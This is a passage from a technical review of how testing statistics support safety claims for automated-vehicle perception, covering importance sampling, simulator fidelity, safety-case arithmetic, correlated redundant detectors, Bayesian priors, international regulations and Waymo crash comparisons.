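Ten thousand plain simulations produced no crash. A crude alternative made the detector miss the vehicle half the time, then weighted the results to correct for the added misses. This caused crashes in 77 of 100 runs, but the estimated crash probability was 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸. With 1,000 runs, the estimate was about 18,000 times as large, still far below the adaptive method's 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. A few runs with relatively large weights determined the crude method's estimate, so a method can produce many crashes and still estimate their probability poorly.

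Even the adaptive figure is accurate only if the perception error model is. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of successive misses, which assumes that the misses are independent given the vehicle's type, position and visibility. If one car in a million has a surface that the detector never recognises, the true crash probability is at least about 200 million times the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their model leaves out weather, time of day and reflections.

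*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulated scene where another vehicle cuts in. The simulator adds errors to that vehicle's perceived position. There were no collisions in 2,000 random runs, which by the zero-failure rule limits the collision rate to about 0.15% for this scene and error model. A reinforcement-learning search then caused collisions in almost 95% of 300 runs. A second method, which looks for more probable and more varied failures, caused nine in 300.

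Neither result is a failure rate for the road. Warner and colleagues wanted to find and diagnose failures, and their error model is an assumed upper limit on sensor error, not a measurement. The reinforcement-learning search also tended to find the same pattern repeatedly, which can make an estimate misleading. If a system can fail in both glare and fog but the search finds only the glare failures, the estimate may look very precise while leaving out every failure in fog.

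In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the crash rate in deployment. They represent the operational distribution with simulated traffic in which other road users behave as people do in recorded driving, with dangerous manoeuvres at their natural frequency. They then make these manoeuvres more frequent in a second version and use importance weights to correct the crash rate for this change.

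The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles for Autoware, an open-source driving system. This is about a thousand times the human rate. To check the traffic model, it also compares crashes between simulated human drivers with Michigan records. The simulated rate was 2.93 crashes per million miles, and the recorded rate was 3.00.

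Such close agreement is good evidence about the average frequency of human crashes, but weaker evidence about how people react to an automated vehicle that brakes at odd moments. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, often enough for plain simulation to measure. The method would be much more useful for a vehicle as safe as a human driver, which would crash about once every 330,000 miles. Liu and colleagues mainly study the decisions of a vehicle whose components work properly, so their crash rate is weak evidence about perception errors.

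The same study shows why weighting is necessary. In a separate test of basic skills, Autoware collided in 79% of runs in which someone crossed the road away from a crossing. This is a serious weakness, but Liu and colleagues oversampled high-risk cases for this test and didn't weight the results, so 79% is not the share of such encounters that would end in a collision on the road.

### Checking the simulator

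Importance weights correct for the difference between the test distribution and the simulator's model of operation, but not for differences between the simulator and the road. Zhao and colleagues split the gap between a simulated and a real estimate into chance variation in the simulated runs, chance variation in the real runs, and the simulator's bias. More data reduces the chance variation, but reducing the bias requires a better simulator.

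In their invented example, described earlier, 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones gave a confidence of 0.83 that the two rates agree to within 2 percentage points, below the 0.95 they required. The 0.83 comes from a bell curve centred on the measured difference of 1.15 points. Its standard deviation is 0.88 points, which combines the standard errors of 0.81 for the real estimate and 0.33 for the simulated one.

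Doubling the number of simulations to 4,000 gives 102 near misses and raises the confidence to 0.91. Most of this gain comes from the rise in the simulated near-miss rate from 2.25% to 2.55%. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, the confidence would have risen only to 0.84, and to no more than 0.85 even with unlimited simulations, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 real scenarios. An improved simulator then has 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and narrowly passes.

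Finally, they run 50,000 scenarios on the improved simulator and get a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from about 2.7 to 3.0%. This interval is only for the simulator's rate. The 500 real scenarios give an interval of about 1.8 to 5.0% for the road, and the simulator has only been shown to agree with them to within 2 points. Zhao and colleagues say that combining the two kinds of evidence properly would take a Bayesian model, which they leave to future work. A tolerance of 2 points is useless for a failure that happens once in a million scenarios, and they note that relative error often matters more in a real safety case.

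*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that repeating simulations doesn't remove systematic modelling errors, and finds no general confidence score for simulation results. One method it discusses, *Sim2Val* (2025), uses simulation to make an estimate from real driving more precise, not to replace it. The simulator recreates scenes that a car has driven, so each real result is paired with a simulated one. The average difference within these pairs shows how far off the simulator is, and many additional simulations reduce the chance variation in the estimate.

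For estimating the closest distance to another road user at intersections, 138 real scenes, each paired with a simulation, plus 781 further simulations were as informative as 807 real scenes alone. The correlation between real and simulated results was above 0.9. The method works well for a quantity that can be measured in every scene, such as a distance. For very rare failures, it has the same weakness as the fidelity test, because the 138 pairs would almost certainly contain none.

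## From perception test results to a claim about vehicle safety

Even a sound estimate of a detector's miss rate doesn't establish how often a vehicle will hurt someone. Engineers connect the two in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They start with a limit on harm for the whole vehicle and use it to derive limits for its components that can be checked by testing. Every step relies on an assumption about how the data were obtained.

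### A target for one component

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vehicle that must stop wherever there is a stop sign. A neural network reports whether a camera image contains one. The developers must show with 99.99% confidence that the network misses the sign in at most 0.2% of images that contain one. They test it on a representative sample of 100,000 images with stop signs from public streets in Germany, and it passes if it misses fewer than 149. If the true miss rate were 0.2%, we would expect 200 misses, and the chance of getting fewer than 149 would be about one in 10,000.

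The test set leaves out images without stop signs, although most road images have none. This is valid because the target is a conditional probability, the probability of a miss given that there is a sign. If the team records images at random and discards just those without a stop sign, the remaining images are i.i.d. draws from the distribution the target refers to, with clear, faded and half-hidden signs in their natural proportions.

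Adding chosen images changes those proportions. Suppose the network misses 0.08% of clear signs and 4% of partly covered ones, and 1% of signs are partly covered. We would expect about 119 misses, so the network should pass. If the engineers raise the share of partly covered signs in the test set to 10%, we would expect 472 misses, and the same network will fail.

A bad network can also pass. If it misses 0.1% of clear signs and 20% of covered ones, its true miss rate is 0.3%, but it will probably pass a test in which only 0.2% of the signs are covered. A team could create such a test by accident if it uses an older detector to find its stop-sign images, because that detector may overlook covered signs. The team would avoid this problem by looking up the signs' positions on a complete map.

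The limit of 149 holds only if the vehicle never leaves the conditions the test covers. Kläs and colleagues suppose that 0.05% of uses fall outside them, for example because the vehicle has crossed into France or the signs have a new design. Nobody can sample such inputs representatively, so they assume the network always fails on them. This leaves 0.15% for misses inside the tested conditions, or roughly 105 in 100,000 images. The 0.05% comes from fleet data and expert judgement rather than random sampling.

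Wrong labels reduce the allowance further. If 0.1% of labels are wrong, about 100 of the images might each contain a miss that the test doesn't count, and the limit falls from 149 to 64. Kläs and colleagues make this pessimistic assumption because images that are hard to label are often hard for the network too. With both deductions, the network could miss only about 25 signs.

They also mention correlation between images as a threat but don't quantify it. If the 100,000 images show 10,000 signs ten times each, and misses of the same sign have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 18,000. The limit then falls from 149 to roughly 80, even with perfect labels.

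A warning system can raise the permitted miss rate. In the example, a runtime check detects 85 of 200 misses, which supports a claim that it detects at least 30% of misses in general. Together with a GPS check for vehicles that have left Germany, this raises the permitted miss rate from 0.15% to 0.25%. The 200 misses must come from the random test, since a collection of known failures may be easier or harder to detect. The example still narrowly fails, because 200 misses in 100,000 images give an upper limit of about 0.26% on the miss rate.

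### From missed objects to collisions

The stop-sign target doesn't include how often a vehicle meets a stop sign. To get a rate per kilometre, we have to multiply by that frequency. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, do this for a car that drives along a straight road at constant speed and brakes for stationary obstacles:

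collisions per km = obstacles per km × misses per obstacle

The target is less than one collision in 100,000 km. If road statistics show fewer than one obstacle per 100 km, and perception tests show that the car misses fewer than one obstacle in 1,000, the car meets the target.

Each of these limits may be wrong by chance, the first with probability at most α₁ and the second with probability at most α₂. By the union bound, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most α₁ + α₂. Two limits at 95% confidence therefore support a claim about the collision rate at 90% confidence, or 90.25% if the limits come from independent data. Kläs and colleagues also combine two limits in the stop-sign example, each at 99.99% confidence, but state 99.99% for the result. The guaranteed confidence is 99.98%. The difference is small here but would matter in an argument with dozens of limits.

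The two limits also need separate sampling assumptions. The road segments must be representative of the roads the car will use, and the obstacles in the perception test must be representative of the obstacles on those roads. If the road statistics count lost loads and fallen branches but the perception test uses cardboard boxes, multiplying the two limits doesn't give a collision rate for any road.

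As the car approaches an obstacle, it takes several measurements, and it fails to brake only if all of them are wrong. If it takes five measurements and each fails 10% of the time, the chance of a collision would be one in 100,000 if the errors were independent. But successive measurements are rarely independent. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore rely only on the fact that the chance of all five failing can't exceed the chance of a given one failing, which limits the chance of a collision to 10% however the errors are related.

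If the developers don't know at which distance the sensor works best, they can use the failure rate of a randomly chosen measurement, since the failure rate at the best distance can't be above the average. The choice of measurement mustn't depend on the sensor's output, because sampling only when the system estimated that an obstacle was near would leave out the approaches in which it detected nothing.

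To prove that a car is unsafe, Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume independence, since it is the most favourable case they consider plausible. In the example with five measurements, the true chance of a collision is then between one in 100,000 and one in 10. Testing single measurements can't narrow this range, so the developers would have to test whole approaches.

Measuring how often obstacles appear separately from how often perception misses them can greatly reduce the driving needed. For a target of one collision per million km at 90% confidence, Vaicenavicius and colleagues set limits of one obstacle per 1,000 km and one miss per 1,000 obstacles. If both true rates are half these limits, 15,922 perception tests and 26,498 km of road data give an 80% chance of passing the test for each limit. A direct test of the whole car that allows one collision would take about 3.9 million km, and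 the car would have a 75% chance of passing.

However, at one obstacle per 2,000 km, a car would have to drive about 32 million km to meet 15,922 obstacles. The method therefore saves driving only if the developers can obtain the obstacles without driving. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments, which raise the same question of realism as staged scenes.

Their example assumes that the car always brakes once it detects an obstacle, and that unnecessary braking is harmless. In a real vehicle, the driving software can also fail, and it is more likely to fail when perception is late or wrong. In one set of experiments in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), the failure rate of the driving software ranges from 10⁻⁶ after correct detection to 0.001 after a perception failure. At these rates, if perception failed for 1% of hazards, those hazards would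 cause about ten times as many accidents as the other 99%. A calculation that used only the rate after correct detection would leave out most of the risk.

### Redundant detectors

The limit for perception as a whole may be too low for any direct test to confirm, so developers often rely on redundancy. Suppose a vehicle has two pedestrian detectors and reacts if either finds someone. If each misses a fraction p of pedestrians and their errors are independent, both miss the same person with probability p². To show that the pair misses at most one person in a million, developers then need only show that each detector misses at most one in 1,000. By the zero-failure rule, this takes about 3,700 error-free items per detector for 95% confidence that both limits hold, whereas testing the pair directly would take 3 million.

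If the errors have a correlation of ρ, and p is small, the probability that both detectors miss the same person is about

ρ · p + p²

If each detector misses a person with probability p of one in 1,000, and the correlation ρ between their misses is only 0.01, the pair misses 11 people in a million instead of the one expected if the misses were independent. Adding the second detector reduces the miss rate by a factor of at most 1/ρ, however small p is.

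Gottschalk and colleagues measured this correlation for small networks that recognise handwritten letters or the pictures in CIFAR-10. Pairs of networks trained on the same data had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Changing the network's architecture or its random starting point made almost no difference. Training the two networks on different data reduced the correlation to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for pictures. At a correlation of 0.6, adding a second network reduces the miss rate by only about 40%.

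Training networks with a strong penalty for making the same mistakes brought the correlation between their errors on letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. Showing five networks three-dimensional digits from different angles worked better, and their errors had an average correlation of about 0.25.

When both networks were most confident, their errors coincided almost perfectly. Wrong labels may explain part of this, because a mislabelled image makes both networks appear wrong. Still, the overlap is a reason to doubt that checking the networks' confidence at runtime would detect the errors they share.

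These experiments used toy images, so the correlations may differ for a camera, a radar and a laser scanner in traffic. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) calculates how small the correlations must be for testing to be feasible. In its example, three identical sensors take a majority vote and together are allowed at most one dangerous error in 10 million hours. Testing a single sensor to this standard takes 19.2 million hours without an error. If the three sensors' errors are independent, 40 hours are enough. At a correlation of 0.0001, testing takes about 5,900 hours, which is still feasible.

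Even tiny correlations between sensor errors have large effects because the errors are so rare. If each sensor makes one error in 10 million hours and takes 20 measurements a second, the chance of an error in a particular measurement is about one in 700 billion. With a correlation of 0.00001, the chance that a second sensor errs at the same moment as the first is about one in 100,000. This makes the system's error rate about seven million times higher than if errors were independent. Gottschalk and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 for different views. At that correlation, the model of Berk and colleagues gives a three-sensor system 55% of the error rate of a single sensor.

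Different types of sensor can also fail together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that sunlight may blind a camera but leave radar unaffected, whereas software faults can freeze or delay data before the vehicle combines its sensors' readings. Calibration faults can shift the positions of objects while each sensor still appears to work normally. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) adds that using sensors with different operating principles can reduce shared influences but not eliminate them. Other safety measures can also fail together. For example, a slippery road can impair both a vehicle's steering control and the braking meant to take over if steering control fails.

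A team that relies on redundancy therefore has to test its detectors on the same items to measure how often they fail together. If both detectors miss the same person once in a million times, showing this takes at least 3 million people, as many as the direct test. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion about proving a low correlation. At the correlations they measured, redundancy would reduce the data needed by at most a factor of ten. Redundancy may still make a vehicle much safer, but the team can't include most of that benefit in a statistical claim.

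### Adding earlier evidence

Developers usually know something about a system before its final test. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge as a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test. But hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor needs to justify only a partial statement, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with this statement gives the least favourable result.

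*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) proves that the worst prior contains only two possible failure rates. Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the rate is at most ε and wants to show that it is at most b, which is larger. If n i.i.d. tests produce no failure, the worst prior gives probability θ to a rate of exactly ε and the rest to a rate just above b. The assessor's confidence in b after the test is then at least

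θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ)

Suppose the claim is that a detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000, and the assessor is already 90% confident that it misses at most one in 100,000. About 8,300 error-free tests then raise confidence in the claim to 95%, compared with 30,000 under the zero-failure rule. An assessor who starts at 50% confidence needs about 32,700 tests, which is no saving. If the assessor's prior confidence is only that the detector misses at most one in 10,000, the guaranteed confidence in the claim stays at its prior level however many tests the detector passes.

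Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, say that the method could reduce testing to a feasible level if prior confidence is already relatively high. The evidence for this confidence may include tests on critical cases, since a detector deserves more trust if it has passed a demanding search for faults. But there is no formula for converting passes on, say, 2,000 critical cases into a confidence level such as 90%. An assessor who uses a test result to set the prior also mustn't count it again in the method's calculation.

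The method usually still assumes i.i.d. tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that doubts about independence can eventually reduce confidence even if no test fails. For example, an assessor might be 99% sure that the tests are independent and the detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000, and assign the remaining 1% to the possibility that it misses one in 1,000 and all the tests have the same outcome. The probability of the second possibility rises to about 3% after 100,000 successes and to 60% after 500,000. This is because 500,000 successes in a row are unlikely if the tests are independent and the miss rate is one in 100,000, but likely if every test repeats the same result.

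A few isolated failures can therefore increase confidence in the long run, because they are evidence that the tests don't all repeat the same result. This is uncomfortable for a regulator, but it follows from doubting that the tests are independent. It is better to remove that doubt by sampling at random from many separate drives.

The records can also lack necessary detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that gives only the total of four failures doesn't show how many were missed dangers. They find that claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic even if assessors try to use the data cautiously.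 They also say that treating decisions as i.i.d. is at best an approximation, because a vehicle's successive decisions influence one another.

Conservative Bayesian inference is most useful when the prior evidence is strong and others can examine it. Salako and Muhammad describe recent work that combines it with staged deployment, in which safe early operation supports further operation while the initial risk stays limited. Other extensions use driving data from before a software update as evidence about the new version, if there is good reason to assume the update is an improvement.

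### Safety-case templates

A safety-case template sets out the claims in advance, and developers fill in the figures and evidence. *The missing link* presents such a template for perception. For each hazard, it multiplies the frequency of the driving situation, the probability that perception makes a dangerous series of errors in that situation, and the probability that those errors lead to a crash. It then breaks the second probability down by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowded streets. Each combination of situation and condition has its own test set, which should be a random sample of the frames in which both occur. This repeats the restriction from the stop-sign example for each combination.

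Salay and colleagues applied the template to a laser-scan detector, using the hazard of a stopped car ahead. The vehicle's software stops tracking the car after nine consecutive misses, and about five more misses lead to a crash. They therefore calculated the chance of at least 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 frames. The test frames came from KITTI, which they treated as representative of summer driving in a small German city.

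| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Limit on the chance of 14 or more misses | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |

The combined limit is about one crash in 10,000 approaches. Under the conservative assumptions that there is a stopped car at every junction and that junctions are 500 metres apart, this is one crash in about 5,000 km. The example covers a single hazard and is only meant to demonstrate the method, but it also shows how sensitive such a calculation is.

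Crowded scenes make up about 4% of driving but contribute almost nine-tenths of the limit because the test set contains so few crowded frames. The detector did slightly better in these scenes than in others. At the measured miss rate of 4.5%, the chance of 14 misses in a crowded approach would be about one in 9 million. Salay and colleagues also use the normal approximation, which is unreliable for 3 misses in 67 frames. The exact binomial limit at the same confidence is a miss rate of about 15%, and at that rate the chance of 14 misses rises to one in 27.

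The calculation also assumes that misses in successive frames are independent. Without this assumption, Markov's inequality gives a limit of 26% for ordinary scenes instead of one in 87,000. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were like this, the true crash rate would be at least ten times their limit.

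Salay and colleagues' template properly accounts for critical cases by making each dangerous condition a stratum with its own random sample and frequency. Hand-picked cases don't enter the calculation. The search for unlisted hazards supports a separate claim, that the list of conditions is sufficiently complete. As possible evidence for that claim, they mention a US list of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. Using it this way assumes that automated vehicles crash in the same kinds of situation as human drivers.

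In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (2019), Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues require developers to argue separately that their test data can reveal faults and that the data are representative. A random test set may support only the second claim. Kläs and colleagues similarly divide their safety case into two branches. In one, developers argue that the failure rate meets a numerical target. In the other, they argue that they have avoided and removed faults as far as is reasonably practicable. Tests on hand-picked cases belong in this second branch.

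An experiment by Burton and colleagues gives an example of evidence for the first claim. They trained a network to detect pedestrians in street images, then covered the lower half of each detected person. Selected parts of the network that had responded to the lower body in 80 to 85% of cases now responded in 5 to 25%. This result gives engineers a reason to check that the test set includes enough people behind pushchairs and street furniture, which an overall miss rate would not have done. The experiment doesn't measure how many people the network would miss if their legs were hidden.

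### What an assessor should ask

An assessor has to examine the random test set and the critical-case set differently, because they support different claims.

| | Random test set | Critical-case set |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Did a random procedure choose the items from all driving that meets the target's condition? | Which faults should these cases reveal, and how did the team look for hazards that weren't on its list? |
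| Counting | How many separate drives, places and people do the items come from? | How many cases remain after the team merges near-copies? |
| Labels | What share of the labels is wrong, compared with the target error rate? | Did several annotators agree on what the hardest images show? |
| Development | Did anyone see test results before the model was final? | Which faults did the developers fix, and did they check the fixes on new cases? |
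| Realism | Are the sensors and software the same as in the vehicle that will go into service? | What evidence is there that staged or simulated cases are as hard as real ones? |
| Conclusion | What is the upper limit, at what confidence level and for which conditions? | Does anyone present the share of failed cases as a failure rate on the road? |

If the safety case multiplies several rates, the assessor should also ask where each rate comes from and whether they all refer to the same objects and conditions. For redundant detectors, the assessor needs the number of items that all of the detectors got wrong.

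If the network fails on critical cases, developers will want to retrain it, and retraining would invalidate any earlier random test. They should therefore test on critical cases first, fix any failures, and run the random test only when they no longer intend to change the network.

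## What standards and regulators require, and what road records add

Standards and laws on automated driving require developers to test dangerous scenarios and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They mostly don't specify how developers can use results from chosen scenarios to support a claim about risk. Crash records from cars in service avoid this problem because the cars meet each situation as often as it really occurs. But each record covers only the software and roads it came from.

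### What the industry standards ask for

ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, covers hazards that arise without any broken part. For example, a detector that misses a pedestrian in low sun may be working as its engineers built it. The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. As Abrecht and colleagues explain, clause 11 requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires them to monitor vehicles in the field, both to check their estimate of that risk and to find new risks that appear as the world changes.

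The standard therefore requires both coverage of known hazards and evidence about risk in operation, and the two need different data. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes the 2019 edition, which dealt with driver assistance. Under that edition, developers identify events that can trigger hazardous behaviour, such as bad weather or poor reflections, and can then test perception in those conditions. The edition does not specify how to carry out the tests.

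Engineers can't stage a scenario they don't know about, so evidence about unknown scenarios has to come mainly from driving where they can turn up by chance. If a car covers 300,000 km of representative driving without a hazardous event from an unlisted scenario, the zero-failure rule gives a 95% upper limit of one such event per 100,000 km. If an event does occur and engineers fix its cause, they can't simply count the old distance toward the limit for the new software.

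In December 2024 ISO published PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Abrecht and colleagues' list of safety concerns helped inspire it. The list includes both poor representativeness, where data don't match the frequencies in the operational design domain (ODD), and poor coverage, where data miss parts of the ODD altogether. The list gives no rule for dividing a test budget between the two, because Abrecht and colleagues think remedies depend on the system.

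UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, lists the claims a safety case should contain but leaves developers to choose much of the evidence. Under the draft that Hoss and colleagues reviewed, a developer claiming that perception performs acceptably needs to give at least a rate of missed objects and a rate of false detections. But the developer of detector A from the earlier comparison could report either 3.45%, the rate on its enriched test set, or 0.503%, the rate when cases appear in their natural proportions.

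ISO 34502 concentrates on coverage. According to BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, it gives guidance on scenario-based safety evaluation during product development. The standard applies to limited-access highways, so a child who runs out between parked vans on a city street is outside its scope.

### Covering scenarios by physical principles

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association prefers scenarios to long test drives. Its *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022) argues that random driving can't rule out hazards that didn't turn up, that there is no legal or social agreement on how much driving is enough, and that random driving is an inefficient way to find the causes of failures.

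The point about efficiency is right, as the earlier comparison of directed and random tests showed, but any finite test can miss hazards, including a list of scenarios. Random driving at least gives an upper limit on the total probability of the hazards that didn't turn up, which a list of scenarios does not.

The association also considers scenario databases built from recordings limited, because their contents depend on how much driving was recorded and a database of images and vehicle paths may leave out the ways an automated car misreads its surroundings. It therefore proposes deriving scenarios from physics. A car can meet an unlimited number of situations, but only a few physical principles govern what can go wrong. For perception, the relevant principles are those governing the propagation of light for cameras, radio waves for radar and infrared for laser scanners. The framework's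 examples for cameras are hidden objects, low contrast and overexposure.

The association says that this can cover all the root causes relevant to safety. That is plausible for sensors, since optics explains why low sun washes out an image, but not for neural networks. Whether a network overlooks someone in an unusual costume in good light depends on what it learned from its training data, which optics can't explain.

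Traffic data have a supporting role in the framework. Engineers compare the scenarios with crash databases from Germany, the US and Japan to look for gaps in coverage, and they use observed traffic to set the range of each test. For example, a vehicle changing lanes in the tests moves sideways at no more than 1.8 metres per second. Within these ranges, the automated car must avoid every collision that a competent and careful human driver would avoid.

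In the framework, that driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds before the brakes act, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g within 0.6 seconds. At 60 km/h, the driver needs about 42 metres to stop for a stationary car. A camera recording ten images a second can take eleven in the 1.15 seconds before braking starts. An automated car that brakes equally hard could therefore miss the stationary car in several successive images and still stop within the same distance, depending on how much time its own computer and brakes need.

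Engineers use the frequencies in the traffic data to help decide which scenarios to test, but not to weight the results. A collision counts as a failure whether the scenario is common or rare. This is a demanding requirement for each scenario on the list, but passing it doesn't give an estimate of how often the car will crash.

### UN rules and the meaning of "representative"

Governments are now writing similar ideas into law, using a scale of automation. On this scale, a Level 3 system drives but needs someone ready to take over, while a Level 4 system needs nobody to take over within its operational design domain (ODD).

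In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. One is a global technical regulation, which countries have to put into their own law. The draft that went to the vote, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to run a safety management system and to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They must also write a safety case and monitor their vehicles after deployment.

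The other is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. A co-chair of the group that drafted both texts said in March that they rely more on the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs.

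A safety case needs representative evidence, but engineers and statisticians can mean different things by "representative". In April 2026 the European Commission proposed how to interpret the word in one paragraph of the UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), tests would be representative of other road users if they capture a broad enough range of real behaviour and characteristics relevant to the ODD. The Commission's proposal also encourages manufacturers to show how they calculated the number of participants.

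This definition of "representative" describes coverage. A test with equal numbers of children, wheelchair users and drunk pedestrians covers a broad range of pedestrians, but no street has that mix. An assessor who takes "representative" to mean "in natural proportions" would misunderstand the results.

Another proposal the same month, from the engineering society SAE, would let assessors name situations missing from a manufacturer's evidence and ask for further tests, including variations at or beyond the edge of the ODD, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This has a statistical advantage, because a manufacturer can't have tuned its software to scenarios the assessor chooses afterward. But the scenarios are still hand-picked unless the assessor draws them at random.

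Both proposals were written for non-binding guidance. A UN working party adopted a version of this guidance in September 2026, and another revision was circulating in November, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide on NewlyPossible.org.

### European, Chinese and American rules

The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles on predefined routes or in predefined areas, as well as automated valet parking. It defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Overall risk is an average over operation, so a manufacturer needs to know how often different situations arise.

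A footnote suggests a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the zero-failure rule, showing directly, with 95% confidence, that vehicles meet this target takes 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles that each drive twelve hours a day would need about four and a half years. So a manufacturer can't show this by test driving before it sells the vehicles, and has to argue from other evidence.

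The regulation also sets a minimum list of scenarios. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If the pedestrian was hidden, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. These requirements are absolute, but tests can only put an upper limit on the failure rate, at a given confidence level. A hundred test-track runs without a failure give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3% on the failure rate under the conditions on that track.

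The EU asks for both coverage and a limit on overall risk, and lets the manufacturer choose the metrics and method that connect them. A manufacturer that departs from the listed parameters must support its assumptions with data from vehicles in service.

EU law limits such vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March to prepare for lifting the limit, starting with valet parking. Its tests include placing the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the top of a ramp. Even if these positions were a random sample, a vehicle that passed in all eight could still have a failure rate as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

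The test object is also a problem, because the manufacturer specifies it and the regulation defines it as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. The manufacturer of a system that can't detect toddlers could therefore specify a larger dummy. The approval authority would have grounds to challenge this, because it sets the pass criteria and another clause requires the vehicle to avoid all collisions with road users in its path.

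On 30 July 2026, China issued GB 44721-2026, a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems other than automated parking. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires manufacturers to run simulations, field tests and road tests. It will apply to new vehicle types at first and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

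*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes an approval process in which inspectors will review the manufacturer's safety management and safety case, then run confirmation tests. This division is sensible because a few tests can expose a false claim in the safety case but can't measure a low failure rate.

The Chinese benchmark is a qualified and attentive driver, which is a stricter standard than the average human driver. A manufacturer can't take this benchmark directly from ordinary crash statistics, because they include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The manufacturer needs either a model of an attentive driver, like the Japanese one, or crash data that excludes inattentive drivers.

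The US is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said it would develop requirements for how automated vehicles behave. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency will first ask for comments to identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. The agency wants to finish before President Trump's term ends. Earlier that year, NHTSA asked for comments on the draft UN regulation, partly to see how that regulation might relate to future US rules.

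Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants standards objective enough for a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. A fixed list of tests would achieve this, but it would have the same weakness as a test set that every developer has seen. The agency could instead publish the range of speeds and positions for each test and draw the exact values at random on the day. The UN's older rule for automated lane keeping already partly does this. According to Hoss and colleagues, the testing body selects and varies the details of its scenarios.

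### What crash records show

Waymo's driverless cars have now covered enough distance for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did this in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation. They took data on Level 4 vehicle crashes from reports that companies must file with the federal government, and data on human drivers' crashes from state databases of police reports.

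These sources count different things. Companies have to report minor contacts that no human driver would mention to the police, so the researchers read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

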